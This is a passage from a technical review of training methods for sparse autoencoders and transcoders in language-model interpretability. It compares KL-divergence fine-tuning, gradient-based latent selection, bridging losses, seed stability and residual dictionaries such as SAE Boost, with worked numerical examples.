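where a tiny constant in the denominator of α prevents division by zero. The training code recomputes α for every batch.

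The loss includes the factor α because MSE and KL divergence have very different scales. Karvonen found that the ratio of MSE to KL divergence ranged from 50 to 1,000, depending on the model, the layer and whether the activations had been normalised. Suppose a batch has an MSE of 2 and a KL divergence of 0.01 nats. Then α is 200, and the loss is ½(2 + 200 × 0.01) = 2, the same as the MSE alone. Any sparsity penalty that worked during the MSE stage therefore keeps roughly the same relative weight, and no new coefficient needs tuning.

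A small change to the SAE's weights might raise the MSE from 2 to 2.01 and lower the KL divergence from 0.01 to 0.009. Without scaling, the sum of the two would rise by 0.009, so training would steer away from the change even though it removes a tenth of the damage to the model's output. With α at 200, the loss would fall from 2 to ½(2.01 + 1.8) = 1.905, so training would move towards the change.

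This only works if α stays constant during backpropagation. If the gradient calculation also took account of how α depends on the weights, the same change would give a new α of 2.01 ÷ 0.009, or about 223. The KL term would become 223 × 0.009 = 2.01, and the loss would rise to 2.01. The KL divergence cancels out completely, leaving ordinary MSE training with an expensive extra forward pass. The code must therefore treat α as a plain number within each batch. The gradient is then

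½(∇MSE + (MSE ÷ KL) ∇KL) = ½ MSE × ∇(log MSE + log KL)

so a 1% fall in the KL divergence is worth as much as a 1% fall in MSE. Karvonen's results fit this reading. Fine-tuning on the KL divergence alone gave almost the same validation loss as fine-tuning on both terms, which would be very unlikely if the KL term had cancelled in the combined loss.

In that experiment, the MSE term did little to narrow the loss gap, but without it the reconstructions moved much further from the original activations. Including the term barely worsens the model's predictions and keeps the SAE closer to what it learned in the first stage.

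The short final stage reduced the loss gap by 20% to 50% across the SAEs Karvonen tested. To compare it with training on both terms throughout, he trained SAEs with about 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, which has roughly twenty times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. Each SAE trained on 500 million tokens. One group used only MSE for the first 475 million and both terms for the last 25 million, while the other used both terms from the start.

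With 40, 80 or 160 active latents, the short final stage matched or beat the full treatment in about half the time. At 160, MSE alone matched or slightly beat the full treatment, though adding the final stage still helped. The short stage also did slightly better in a smaller test on Pythia-160M with 80 active latents.

With 20 active latents, the short fine-tune gave a worse loss than training with both terms throughout, and it had not finished converging. Karvonen suggests that more data or a different learning rate might help. Plausibly, the choice of what to represent matters more with so few active latents, and 25 million tokens may not be enough to change directions the SAE has already learned. If so, the short fine-tune is least reliable for the sparsest SAEs.

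The comparison is biased in both directions. All the runs used the same learning rate and trained on unshuffled text one passage at a time, which removes an advantage the MSE stage would normally have. But the learning rate was a tenth of the one Braun and colleagues used, and nobody retuned it for the runs with both terms throughout. Those runs, oddly, did no better than plain MSE at 160 latents, which may mean they fell short of what the objective can achieve.

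Although α should keep the sparsity penalty in proportion, the L0 of ReLU SAEs drifted during fine-tuning, perhaps because the activations were no longer shuffled. Karvonen corrected this with a controller that raises the penalty by 0.1% after each step if L0 is above its target and lowers it by 0.1% if L0 is below. Without this control, some of the apparent reduction in the loss gap could come from using more latents.

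In most of the SAEs that Karvonen examined, the final KL stage changed the decoder's directions more than the encoder's, although a narrower ReLU SAE showed the opposite. Adjusting only two dimensions of each weight matrix gave more than half of the benefit. Much of the error that the KL stage removes therefore seems to be simple, and the compute-intensive part of end-to-end training may be mostly unnecessary for removing it.

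*ScopeSAE* (2026) first trains a sparse autoencoder on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for about 100 million tokens with a normalised MSE. It then fine-tunes only the decoder for about 20 million more tokens, adding a KL term with a fixed weight and using a tenth of the learning rate. Since the encoder doesn't change, each latent still fires on exactly the same text, and any label based on those examples still applies, but the latent's contribution to the reconstruction can change. The decoder also can't compensate if the encoder has ignored something important, so this method loses part of the benefit that end-to-end training is meant to provide.

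### One name for different objectives

The term "end-to-end" now covers substantially different losses. Karvonen describes the method of Braun and colleagues as training on KL divergence and MSE throughout, and uses that as his baseline. But only one of their two versions, the downstream one, includes MSE, and it is measured at the layers after the SAE. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* compares fine-tuning the model with end-to-end SAEs trained on KL divergence alone, using TopK to enforce sparsity.

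| Objective called end-to-end | KL on the output | MSE at the SAE's layer | MSE at later layers | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braun and colleagues, plain | Yes | No | No | L1 penalty |
| Braun and colleagues, downstream | Yes | No | Yes | L1 penalty |
| Karvonen | Yes | Yes | No | TopK |
| *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* | Yes | No | No | TopK |

Without an MSE term at its own layer, an SAE's reconstruction can move as far from the original activation as the later layers allow. Karvonen's combined loss includes this term, which keeps the reconstruction close to the original. His finding that a short final stage matches end-to-end training therefore applies to that combined loss, and it leaves open how the short stage would compare with either loss from 2024. Braun and colleagues had suggested trying the error at the SAE's own layer as an addition, so the combined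 loss is closer to a test of their suggestion than to a repeat of their method.

### Using gradients to choose the latents

Another way to cut the cost is to use the model's gradient without putting the model's output in the loss. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, change only the rule by which a TopK SAE picks its active latents. Their gradient SAE gives each latent the score

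scoreᵢ = zᵢ(1 + β|dᵢ · g|)

and keeps the k latents with the highest scores. Here zᵢ is the latent's value, dᵢ is its dictionary direction, g is the gradient of the model's cross-entropy loss with respect to the activation, and β is a constant unrelated to the β in the downstream loss. The product zᵢ|dᵢ · g| is a linear estimate of how much the loss would change if the latent were switched off.

The experiments use β = 100,000, so the gradient strongly influences which latents are selected. Suppose one latent has a value of 3 and |d · g| = 0.0001, while another has a value of 1 and |d · g| = 0.001. Ordinary TopK would rank the first higher. Under the new rule, the scores are 3 × 11 = 33 and 1 × 101 = 101, so the second ranks higher. The score affects only the selection, so the second latent, if selected, still enters the reconstruction with its value of 1.

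After that, training uses ordinary reconstruction error. The gradient still shapes the dictionary, because latents that the rule leaves out receive no updates, and the SAE has to reconstruct activations from directions that affect the loss. Olmo and colleagues had also tried putting gradients in the loss itself, but found this unstable and computationally demanding.

This rule is closely related to the Fisher matrix. If the next token were drawn from the model's own distribution, the average of (dᵢ · g)² would be dᵢᵀFdᵢ, which measures how sensitive the output is to movement along dᵢ. The gradient for the token that actually came next gives a single noisy sample of that sensitivity. The gradient is also a local measure, so plateaus around real activations could make it inaccurate. In tests on GPT-2, Olmo and colleagues found that the linear estimate predicted changes in loss much better than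 the length of a perturbation did, especially in later layers and for smaller perturbations.

The gradient is measured at the original activation and doesn't depend on the SAE, so a lab could in principle compute it once, store it beside the activation, shuffle the pairs and reuse them for many SAEs. Compared with storing activations alone, this takes an extra backward pass and about twice the storage, and the forward pass can't stop early at the SAE's layer.

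On layer 7 of GPT-2 small, with about 14 million training tokens, gradient SAEs had roughly the same reconstruction error as TopK SAEs and added slightly less to the model's loss at a given L0. With 32 active latents per token, 34% of the gradient SAE's latents were dead, compared with 43% for TopK and 29% for an end-to-end SAE. The training runs were very short, and the researchers counted a latent as dead after only five batches without activity, so these percentages are more useful for comparing the methods than for estimating how much of a dictionary is usable.

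A more basic problem is that g depends on the correct next token. As Olmo and colleagues define the method, the SAE needs this gradient whenever it selects latents, so it can't encode the last token of a prompt unless the next token is supplied. That information may itself help the SAE keep latents that favour the right answer. An end-to-end SAE uses the model's output only during training and afterwards needs only the activation. Taking the gradient from the model's own predictions would remove the need for the correct token, but that would be a different method from the one they tested.

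### Transcoders and many layers at once

Much of the recent work on output matching uses transcoders, which take an MLP's input and predict its output through a sparse set of latents. A transcoder replaces the MLP's computation, whereas an SAE reconstructs an activation the model has already computed. Researchers can replace every MLP with a transcoder and study the result as a simplified version of the model, so errors at the output are especially important.

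*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes two standards for such a replacement. Reconstruction is how closely the transcoder's output matches the MLP's, and replacement is how closely the whole modified model matches the original, in KL divergence and in its most likely next token. The two standards can rank methods differently. The transcoders' reconstruction error fell between those of two methods that keep a sparse selection of the model's own neurons, but their KL divergence was substantially higher than that of every neuron-based method.

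*Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) followed Karvonen in adding a short KL fine-tuning stage, this time for transcoders, and found that it can improve performance when the transcoder replaces the MLP in the model. The language models were small, with 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters.

When transcoders replace many layers and the loss depends only on the final output, a later transcoder can learn to correct an earlier one's errors, which can't happen with a single SAE. The full replacement then works well, but each transcoder combines the original layer's computation with corrections for other transcoders' errors.

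In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) studied what reasoning training had changed in a 7-billion-parameter model. At each of the 28 layers, they kept the MLP from before that training and added a small transcoder to supply the difference. Their loss combines the KL divergence at the output, a normalised squared error at every layer, an L1 penalty and what they call bridging losses.

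A bridging loss penalizes differences from the original model's output when the early layers run in one model and the rest run in the other. At each layer, the replacement's activations continue through the original's remaining layers, and the original's activations continue through the replacement's. Hu and colleagues present this as a natural extension of end-to-end SAE training. With 28 layers, original and replacement layers can be mixed in 2²⁸ ways, about 268 million, but the bridging losses cover only the mixtures that switch models once.

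Without the bridging losses, the error in the activations stayed low, but replacing only some of the layers with transcoders raised the KL divergence substantially. Matching the final output and staying close to the intermediate activations was not enough to make the layers interchangeable. With the bridging losses, replacing some of the layers always did less damage than replacing all of them, which is what one would expect if the later transcoders weren't relying on particular errors from the earlier ones.

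The complete replacement was accurate even with few active latents. Its top prediction differed from the reasoning model's on 9.2% of tokens with an average of 10 active latents per layer and token, and on 13.6% with an average of 0.1. The rate was 28.5% when the old MLPs were put into the reasoning model without transcoders. Fine-tuning those MLPs directly, with no sparsity requirement, gave 8.5%, so the transcoders had little room to improve. A full transcoder would probably do worse, because here the old MLPs still do most of the computation and the latents account only for what reasoning training changed. The results still show that training on the output is practical in a model far larger than GPT-2 small.

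Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, found a related weakness using a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They compared transcoders with a method that splits up the model's weights instead of its activations. Transcoders trained end to end were less robust than the weight-based method when the evaluation procedure differed from the one used in training. The comparison comes from a group promoting the weight-based method, but it agrees with Hu and colleagues' result after removing the bridging losses. A dictionary is trained to match the output with certain layers replaced and others intact, and a low KL divergence under those conditions doesn't guarantee a low one in a different arrangement.

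## Whether matching the output finds the features the model uses

Braun and colleagues presented end-to-end training as a way to find functionally important features, by which they mean features that matter for explaining the model's behaviour on its training distribution. This claims more than a smaller loss gap, and the argument for it runs roughly as follows:

1. A feature matters to an explanation of the model through its effect on the model's output.
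2. The KL divergence between the original and the spliced output measures how much of that effect a dictionary misses.
3. So a dictionary with a low KL divergence contains the features that the model uses.

Someone can accept both premises and still reject the conclusion, and most of the evidence bears on that step.

### The premises

Some latents clearly affect the output. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) cites an experiment in which clamping a latent for Arabic text to a high value made a one-layer transformer more likely to produce Arabic. But in the paper's own experiments, most latents of standard SAEs had no causal effect on the model's computation. Such a latent can have a clear label and track a real pattern in the text without explaining anything the model does.

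Larger dictionaries are more likely to learn distinctions the model doesn't use, because they tend to split one latent into several narrower ones. MSE rewards any split that improves the reconstruction, whether or not later layers treat the narrower latents differently. This is a good reason to include the model's output in the training objective.

The KL divergence measures only how the whole reconstruction, x̂, affects the output. All the active latents contribute to x̂ together, so a low value doesn't show that any particular latent affected the output. The divergence is also averaged over ordinary text, which can hide failures on rare kinds of sentence.

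A low KL divergence shows that x̂ contains enough information for the remaining layers to make nearly the same predictions. This isn't enough to conclude that the autoencoder has found the features the model uses, because many different activations can lead to the same prediction, and the later layers may process them in different ways.

### A shortcut with no KL divergence

Matching the output can fail to find the features the model uses. In a small invented model, the activation at the SAE's layer has three coordinates. The first, a, is 1 when France has been mentioned in the text, and the second, b, is 1 when the text contains a request for a capital. The third, which starts at 0, makes the model predict "Paris". A later MLP adds max(0, a + b − 1) to the third coordinate, and the output depends only on that coordinate.

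After "The capital of France is", the activation is (1, 1, 0). The MLP adds 1 to the last coordinate, the activation becomes (1, 1, 1), and the model predicts "Paris".

One possible dictionary has a latent for France and a latent for capitals. It reconstructs (1, 1, 0) exactly, and the MLP computes the answer from it as usual. Another dictionary has a single latent whose encoder computes ReLU(a + b − 1) and whose direction is (0, 0, 1). Its reconstruction, (0, 0, 1), already contains the answer. The MLP receives a = b = 0 and adds nothing, so the third coordinate stays at 1.

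| | Active latents | Squared error at the SAE's layer | Squared error after the MLP | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France and capital latents | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Paris" latent | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

If the text mentions only France, or only asks for a capital, the "Paris" latent is off and the MLP adds nothing with either dictionary, so the outputs match on every input. With a sparsity penalty of φ per unit of latent activity, the plain end-to-end loss on this prompt is 2φ for the first dictionary and φ for the second, so training would favour the shortcut.

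The second SAE's encoder recalls the capital itself, so a researcher who found the latent labelled "Paris" would wrongly conclude that the model had already recalled it by this layer. The explanation predicts the output perfectly but leaves out how the model recalls the capital, which is what the researcher wanted to understand.

An encoder is only a linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity, so it can replace an easy step like this one but not a long chain of them. However, a dictionary with tens of thousands of latents could replace many individual easy steps.

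The downstream reconstruction term penalises changes to later activations, which raises the loss for the shortcut. If the term adds w per unit of squared error after the MLP, the total loss with the "Paris" latent is φ + 2w, which is higher than the other dictionary's loss when w is more than φ/2. With a smaller w, the shortcut still has the lower loss, so the term discourages alternative computations without ruling them out.

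### What happens in the later layers

Braun and colleagues looked for alternative computations by measuring the squared error between the original and the spliced model's activations at every later layer. They compared SAEs with similar loss gaps, so the spliced models predicted about equally well. At layer 6 of GPT-2 small, the SAE trained on KL divergence and sparsity alone had much larger errors than the local SAE, both at that layer and at every later one.

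With the downstream term, the errors in later layers were very close to those of the local SAE, even though the local SAE used almost twice as many active latents (69 per token against 37). The errors still differed at layer 6 itself, where the downstream loss doesn't penalise them. SAEs at layers 2 and 10 showed the same pattern.

Part of the extra error is a matter of scale. For tokens after the first, the reconstructions had these average lengths, as a fraction of the original activation's length:

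| | Layer 2 | Layer 6 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| End-to-end | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| With downstream term | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.32 |

GPT-2 can tolerate this because each block normalises the residual stream before using it, so a vector at 31% of its proper length gives the next block the same input as the full-length one. The computation still changes somewhat, because the blocks add their outputs to the unnormalised stream. An output that would have been a tenth as long as the stream is now about a third as long, so it changes the stream's direction far more.

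When Braun and colleagues normalised the activations before comparing them, the end-to-end SAEs did much better, but the overall ranking did not change. At the SAE's own layer, both end-to-end methods also reproduced the direction of the original activations significantly less well than the local SAE.

In experiments on the same layer-6 SAEs, Lee and Heimersheim moved activations along the error direction of each kind of end-to-end SAE. The KL divergence stayed low until the activations had moved a distance of about 50, then climbed steeply. That is about 60% of the typical distance between two activations in that layer, which suggests that an end-to-end SAE's reconstruction can be far from the original activation without changing the model's output much.

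None of this proves that the spliced model computes its answers differently. The residual stream carries forward even information that no later layer uses, so an SAE that drops only unused information also causes errors downstream. Suppose the invented model had a fourth coordinate, with a value of 1.4, that nothing used. A dictionary that kept France and capital but dropped this coordinate would have a squared error of about 2 after the MLP, the same as the shortcut.

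Some of the error in real SAEs is harmless in this way. At layer 10, the SAE with the downstream term reproduces the activations' dominant direction almost perfectly at the first token, with a correlation of 0.996 between input and output. The correlation is only 0.262 at other tokens, where the model's output hardly depends on the value in that direction. Large downstream errors show that the spliced model could be using a different route through the network than the original model, as Braun and colleagues also say.

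### Two seeds, two dictionaries

The comparison between random seeds is more troubling for the plain end-to-end loss. Braun and colleagues trained SAEs of each type with different seeds, which changed the starting weights and the sample of text. They then matched each dictionary direction in one SAE to the direction in its counterpart from another seed with the highest cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

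Two local SAEs trained with different seeds learned similar directions, and so did two SAEs trained with the downstream term. Two SAEs trained with the plain end-to-end loss learned quite different directions, although the loss gap and L0 barely changed with the seed for any of the methods. If two dictionaries with different directions match the output equally well, a good match isn't enough to show that either contains the model's own features.

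Some of the disagreement between seeds may come from coordinates that the later layers ignore, in which case the dictionaries would be more alike in function than in geometry. Suppose the later layers use only the first of two coordinates, and two seeds learn the unit directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). Both have the same effect on the output, but their cosine similarity is 0.28, which looks like no match. KL training doesn't constrain the second coordinate, so it can take different values in different seeds.

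The downstream term would also fix the second coordinate, since the residual stream carries it into later activations. Stability could therefore return because the term removes alternative computations, or just because it removes slack in directions that don't matter. The published comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

Reconstruction training also doesn't guarantee that SAEs trained from different seeds will learn the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the features were shared between seeds. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Braun and colleagues used ReLU and L1 throughout, so their local baseline was the more stable type. Paulo and Belrose conclude that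 an SAE's features should be treated as a useful way to divide up activation space, not as a complete list of what the model "truly" uses.

A larger experiment makes instability look less serious. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, differing only in their seeds. A latent counted as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but few latents were near that average. Many reappeared in nearly all of the other SAEs, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

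The unstable latents contributed little to the model's predictions. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one to make the comparison fair. Removing the unstable latents still raised the loss only modestly, while removing the stable ones raised it much more.

Together, the unstable directions occupied a smaller part of activation space than the stable ones, and nearly the same part in every run, so they weren't random. Any two vectors in a plane that aren't parallel span it, so two SAEs can learn the same plane without sharing any direction in it. In a synthetic test with known true features, the SAEs recovered the right subspace but not the individual features.

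These SAEs were all trained on reconstruction error. An obvious next test is whether plain end-to-end SAEs trained from different seeds also learn similar subspaces but different directions. If they do, the seed result is mostly a warning against reading too much into single latents, but if they don't, the end-to-end objective doesn't even determine which part of the activation an SAE describes.

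### How the directions differ

End-to-end training also makes a dictionary's directions less similar to each other. Braun and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each latent and its nearest neighbour in the same dictionary. Among the layer-6 SAEs with similar loss gaps, the average was 0.166 higher in the local SAE than in the plain end-to-end SAE, and 0.04 higher than in the SAE with the downstream term. The confidence intervals were narrow, and the local SAE having more live latents didn't explain the difference.

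Directions that crowd together are a sign of splitting, and a few examples are consistent with this. In one region of the layer-6 dictionaries, the latents of the SAE with the downstream term responded to "by" or "from" in many kinds of contexts, while the local SAE's latents separated "led by", "stop by", "issued by" and "killed by". If these distinctions hardly affect what GPT-2 predicts next, the broader latents are the better description.

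Other regions complicate the comparison. In one devoted mostly to the marker between documents, the SAE with the downstream term had 48 latents, compared with two for the local SAE. The researchers also chose the regions informally, by eye from a two-dimensional map.

Comparing each end-to-end SAE with the local one gives a similar ranking to the seed test. The plain end-to-end directions had low average similarity to their closest local matches, and one group was very dissimilar. With the downstream term, the similarity was much higher, but its distribution had two peaks, so this SAE seems to keep many of the local directions and add a set of its own. The two methods differed in the same way at layers 2, 6 and 10.

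If the new directions were closer to what the model uses, we might expect moving an activation along them to change the output more. Lee and Heimersheim tested this on SAEs with about 30 active latents per token, using latents that weren't active in the passage. All three types had more effect than random directions, but the plain end-to-end latents had the least effect of the three. The local latents had more effect than those trained with the downstream term, at least for short movements.

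The result surprised Lee and Heimersheim, who suggest that the plain end-to-end directions may be spread more evenly through activation space, so that more of each one lies where the model is insensitive. That would be consistent with the slack in the two-coordinate example. The test differs from normal use, though, because it adds a latent to text where the SAE would have left it off. They also warn that comparing SAEs at equal L0 may be unfair, since end-to-end SAEs explain more of the model's performance with the same number of latents. I think the result is weak evidence against the original argument's conclusion, and stronger evidence against assuming that conclusion is true.

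### Keeping the activations close

Karvonen's comparison of fine-tuning on KL divergence alone with fine-tuning on both KL divergence and MSE is a cleaner test of what KL divergence leaves undetermined. The KL-only version had a much higher MSE at almost the same validation loss, so matching the output doesn't determine the reconstruction. Both versions started from the same TopK SAE for Gemma-2-2B, so a different seed or architecture can't explain the gap in MSE.

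The paper's main text calls the mixture "more effective" than KL divergence alone and refers to an appendix for the evidence, but the caption there reports almost no difference in validation loss. The two statements are consistent if "more effective" includes staying near the original activations. If it refers only to the loss gap, the claim is stronger than the experiment supports.

Keeping the reconstruction close to the activation still doesn't determine which features an SAE learns. Karvonen also trained SAEs on both loss terms from the beginning, and their interpretability benchmark results differed enough that he suspects they learned fundamentally different features, despite similar losses. He suggests that these features may be more faithful to the model's computation and harder for people to interpret, or that training on unshuffled text may have hurt the dictionary.

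*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that fine-tuning the model around a fixed SAE lessens this problem, even though the later layers can change to suit the reconstruction. Over 500,000 validation tokens, fine-tuning brought the activations after the SAE slightly closer to the original model's, in both distance and cosine similarity. The researchers conclude that the fine-tuned model follows the original computation more closely than the model without fine-tuning does with the same SAE.

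The frozen dictionary probably helps because it was trained on MSE, so its reconstructions start out near the original activations and the adapted layers only have to correct the remaining error. But the improvement is small, and it was measured only on activations. The adapted layers have different weights, which can produce similar activations through different computations, so the measurement addresses the concern that activations drift from the originals but not the concern that the model itself has changed.

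### Explained performance as a target

The general objection to matching the output is that an SAE trained on the KL divergence may get a better score without being a better explanation. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which Braun and colleagues quote as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Their reply, that an explanation should maximise explained performance, is correct but incomplete. A dictionary that leaves a large loss gap has missed something the model's performance depends on, however tidy its latents are. Their results also show that a local SAE uses many latents to represent things that barely affect the output, and the evidence about seeds doesn't undermine that finding.

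The reply fails when two explanations account for the same performance. The two plain end-to-end SAEs had about the same loss gap and sparsity, but they described the activations with different directions. If the claim is that these directions are the model's units of computation, at least one of the SAEs must be wrong, and possibly both, and explained performance can't be used to tell which. They could both be acceptable if the claim is only that each contains the information the output depends on. That weaker claim is enough for some purposes, such as measuring how much information a layer passes on, but tracing a circuit requires the stronger one.

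The downstream term is added, in effect, because explained performance isn't enough, and it works well by the available measures. But the SAE is then also trained to reduce later-layer error, so a low value is weaker evidence than it would be for an SAE that hadn't been trained on it. Seed stability is a better check because none of the losses optimises for it directly.

A stable dictionary can still be wrong in the same way every time. The local SAEs in these experiments were stable across seeds, but the one at layer 10 had hundreds of latents pointing away from a direction whose exact value the model mostly doesn't use.

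## Training a second dictionary on what the first one misses

End-to-end training produces a new dictionary, so a researcher who has already labelled the latents of an existing SAE has to label the new ones from scratch. The researcher can keep the old labels by freezing the existing SAE and training a second one, called a residual dictionary, to predict its error. The sum of the two outputs replaces the activation. Every latent in the frozen SAE keeps its direction and still fires on the same text.

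*Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAE Boost, a version of this method for SAEs that do badly on specialised text because their training data contained little of it. SAE Boost lowers the spliced model's loss on such text, sometimes by a lot, but much of the gain seems to come simply from training on the new text.

### How SAE Boost works

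For each activation x, the frozen SAE gives a reconstruction x̂ and leaves an error e = x − x̂. The residual dictionary takes the same x as its input and predicts e:

z′ = σ(W′x + b′)

ê = D′z′

loss = ‖e − ê‖² + λ × sparsity penalty

Here σ is a function that sets most latents to zero. The final reconstruction is x̂ + ê. The residual dictionary has no decoder bias, so it outputs exactly zero when none of its latents are active. It should therefore leave x̂ unchanged on ordinary text, provided that its latents stay inactive there.

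Koriagin and colleagues tested this on the residual stream at layer 24 of two models. For Qwen-2.5-7B they trained the first SAE themselves on educational web pages, and for Llama-3.1-8B they used a public SAE. They then trained separate residual dictionaries for chemistry, Russian text and United Nations debates, each with 1,024 latents and a billion training tokens. The Llama SAE has 32,768 latents, eight per coordinate, so each residual dictionary added only about 3% more.

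Training used BatchTopK, which keeps the largest latents across a whole batch, so k is the average number per token and a difficult token can use more. The Qwen SAE had a k of 50 and the residual dictionaries had a k of 5. After training, fixed activation thresholds replaced this rule, so L0, the number of active latents per token, drifts on unfamiliar text. On UN debates, the frozen Qwen SAE uses 56 latents per token, and together with the residual dictionary it uses 61.

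### The pair as one wider dictionary

Adding the outputs is the same as joining the dictionaries side by side:

x̂ + ê = Dz + c + D′z′ = [D D′] [z; z′] + c

Both encoders take x as input, so their weight matrices can be stacked in the same way. After training, the pair is a single SAE with 1,024 more latents than the first. It differs from an ordinary SAE only in that most of its dictionary was fixed before the rest was trained.

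In principle, training the dictionaries one after the other can leave more error than training them together. Suppose, ignoring biases, that half of all activations are (1, 0.5) and half are (1, −0.5). A single latent does best with the direction (1, 0), which leaves errors of (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5). Latents can't be negative, so a second latent can remove only one of these errors. Two latents trained together can each reconstruct one of the activations exactly.

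| Dictionary | Directions | L0 | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.25 |
| Second latent added later | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1.5 | 0.125 |
| Two latents trained together | (0.89, 0.45) and (0.89, −0.45) | 1 | 0 |

Trained SAEs don't show this handicap. In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025) trained eight SAEs in sequence, each on the error left by the previous ones. They compared the sequence with a single SAE trained on the same data, with the same total number of latents and a similar L0. On Gemma 2 2B, the sequence explained 99.5% of the variance and the single SAE 94.8%. The margins were smaller on Pythia-160M (99.8% against 98.7%) and on a one-layer model (96.1% against 94.6%). Retraining from new starting weights also reproduced the sequence's directions more reliably than the single SAE's.

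On Gemma, loss recovered was 1.0000 for the sequence and 0.9780 for the single, jointly trained SAE. A base SAE with an eighth as many latents and a lower L0 also scored 0.9780. The larger SAE should have clearly beaten it, so its training may have been poorly tuned.

The comparison also changes the encoder. In SAE Boost the second encoder receives x, while in the method of Gadgil and colleagues each later encoder receives the remaining error, which depends on all the codes before it. The decoders still join into one dictionary, but the encoder works in eight steps, and some of the improvement could come from choosing latents more carefully. A better encoder probably can't explain all of it. When Engels and colleagues kept the dictionaries of published Gemma SAEs and replaced their encoders with a search for good codes, unexplained variance fell by only 3% to 5%. The comparison makes it plausible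 that training in stages does little harm, but it is weak evidence that stages are better.

### What it recovers on new text

SAE Boost improved both explained variance and the spliced model's loss in every domain:

| Domain | Model | Explained variance | Loss (nats) | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Qwen | 0.571 to 0.716 | 0.935 to 0.767 | 47 to 52 |
| Chemistry | Llama | 0.551 to 0.702 | 1.208 to 0.995 | 52 to 57 |
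| Russian | Qwen | 0.455 to 0.725 | 4.716 to 2.060 | 57 to 62 |
| Russian | Llama | 0.657 to 0.713 | 2.538 to 2.411 | 54 to 59 |
| UN debates | Qwen | 0.693 to 0.774 | 2.464 to 2.279 | 56 to 61 |
| UN debates | Llama | 0.668 to 0.756 | 2.350 to 2.240 | 55 to 60 |

Koriagin and colleagues don't report the loss of the unmodified models, so the exact share of the gap that SAE Boost closed can't be calculated. But the minimum share can be, because the original loss can't be below zero. On Qwen, SAE Boost closed at least 18% of the gap on chemistry, 56% on Russian and 7% on UN debates.

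The Russian result on Qwen is by far the largest, mostly because the first SAE was so bad at Russian. Llama's SAE started at a much lower loss on Russian and improved by only 0.127 nats. Further tests on Qwen covered six more languages. Before the correction, explained variance ranged from 0.35 for Japanese to 0.57 for Dutch. Afterwards, all seven languages were between 0.69 and 0.75, close to the 0.72 that the SAE reaches on general text. Residual dictionaries seem to bring text that the first SAE handled poorly up to the level of general text, but they don't address the error that remains on familiar text.

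Adding a residual dictionary barely changed the loss on general text. Qwen's loss was 2.385 nats with the first SAE alone and at most 2.390 with any of the residual dictionaries, and Llama's changed by less than 0.015 nats in either direction. The residual dictionaries need long training to avoid harming performance on general text. Those trained on fewer than 100 million tokens cut explained variance there by as much as 31%, presumably because their latents had not yet specialised and so fired on text that needed no correction.

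Several residual dictionaries can run at once, but each was trained to correct the frozen SAE without the others present. If two of them fire on the same token, they may correct the same error twice. With all three active, explained variance fell from 0.725 to 0.714 on Russian and by about 0.005 on the other domains. Overlap is evidently rare between domains this different, but dictionaries for more similar domains, such as two branches of chemistry, might interfere more.

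### How much the residual target adds

Koriagin and colleagues compared SAE Boost with other ways of adapting the Qwen SAE on the same number of tokens. Extending the dictionary adds 1,024 new latents and keeps the old ones frozen. Stitching fine-tunes a copy of the whole SAE, picks the 1,024 latents that changed most and adds them to the original. Full fine-tuning adds no latents and keeps training all the existing ones. The table gives explained variance, with L0 in brackets.

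| Method | UN debates | Chemistry | Russian | General text, after adapting to UN debates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE Boost | 0.774 (61) | 0.716 (52) | 0.725 (62) | 0.719 (50) |
| Extended dictionary | 0.774 (64) | 0.726 (56) | 0.741 (71) | 0.716 (52) |
| Stitching | 0.703 (57) | 0.590 (49) | 0.505 (60) | 0.719 (50) |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.850 (50) | 0.837 (50) | 0.829 (50) | 0.515 (81) |

The extended dictionary for UN debates, whose new latents started from random weights, explains the same amount of variance as SAE Boost but uses three more active latents. On chemistry and Russian, extending the dictionary explains slightly more variance than SAE Boost, again with more active latents.

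The near tie isn't surprising, because the two methods have almost the same objective. If the old latents keep their values, the extended dictionary's squared error is

‖x − (Dz + c + D′z′)‖² = ‖e − D′z′‖²

which is what SAE Boost minimises. Freezing the old latents already makes their error the target, whether or not anyone calls it a residual. What separates the methods is probably how they choose active latents. SAE Boost reserves an average of five places for the new ones, whereas in an extended dictionary new and old latents can compete for the same places. Koriagin and colleagues blame this competition for the extended dictionary's slightly worse results on general text.

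A separate test compares the methods at similar sparsity. With k raised from 5 to 10, SAE Boost explains 0.781 of the variance on UN debates at an L0 of 66. Interpolating to the extended dictionary's L0 of 64 gives about 0.778, which is 0.004 more than the extended dictionary explains. The reserved budget is useful, mainly because it protects performance on general text, but it can't explain much of the improvement over the first SAE.

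Full fine-tuning on new data explains the most variance in every domain, with no added latents and fewer active ones. But it makes the SAE much worse on general text, where explained variance falls from 0.719 to 0.515 even though L0 rises to 81.

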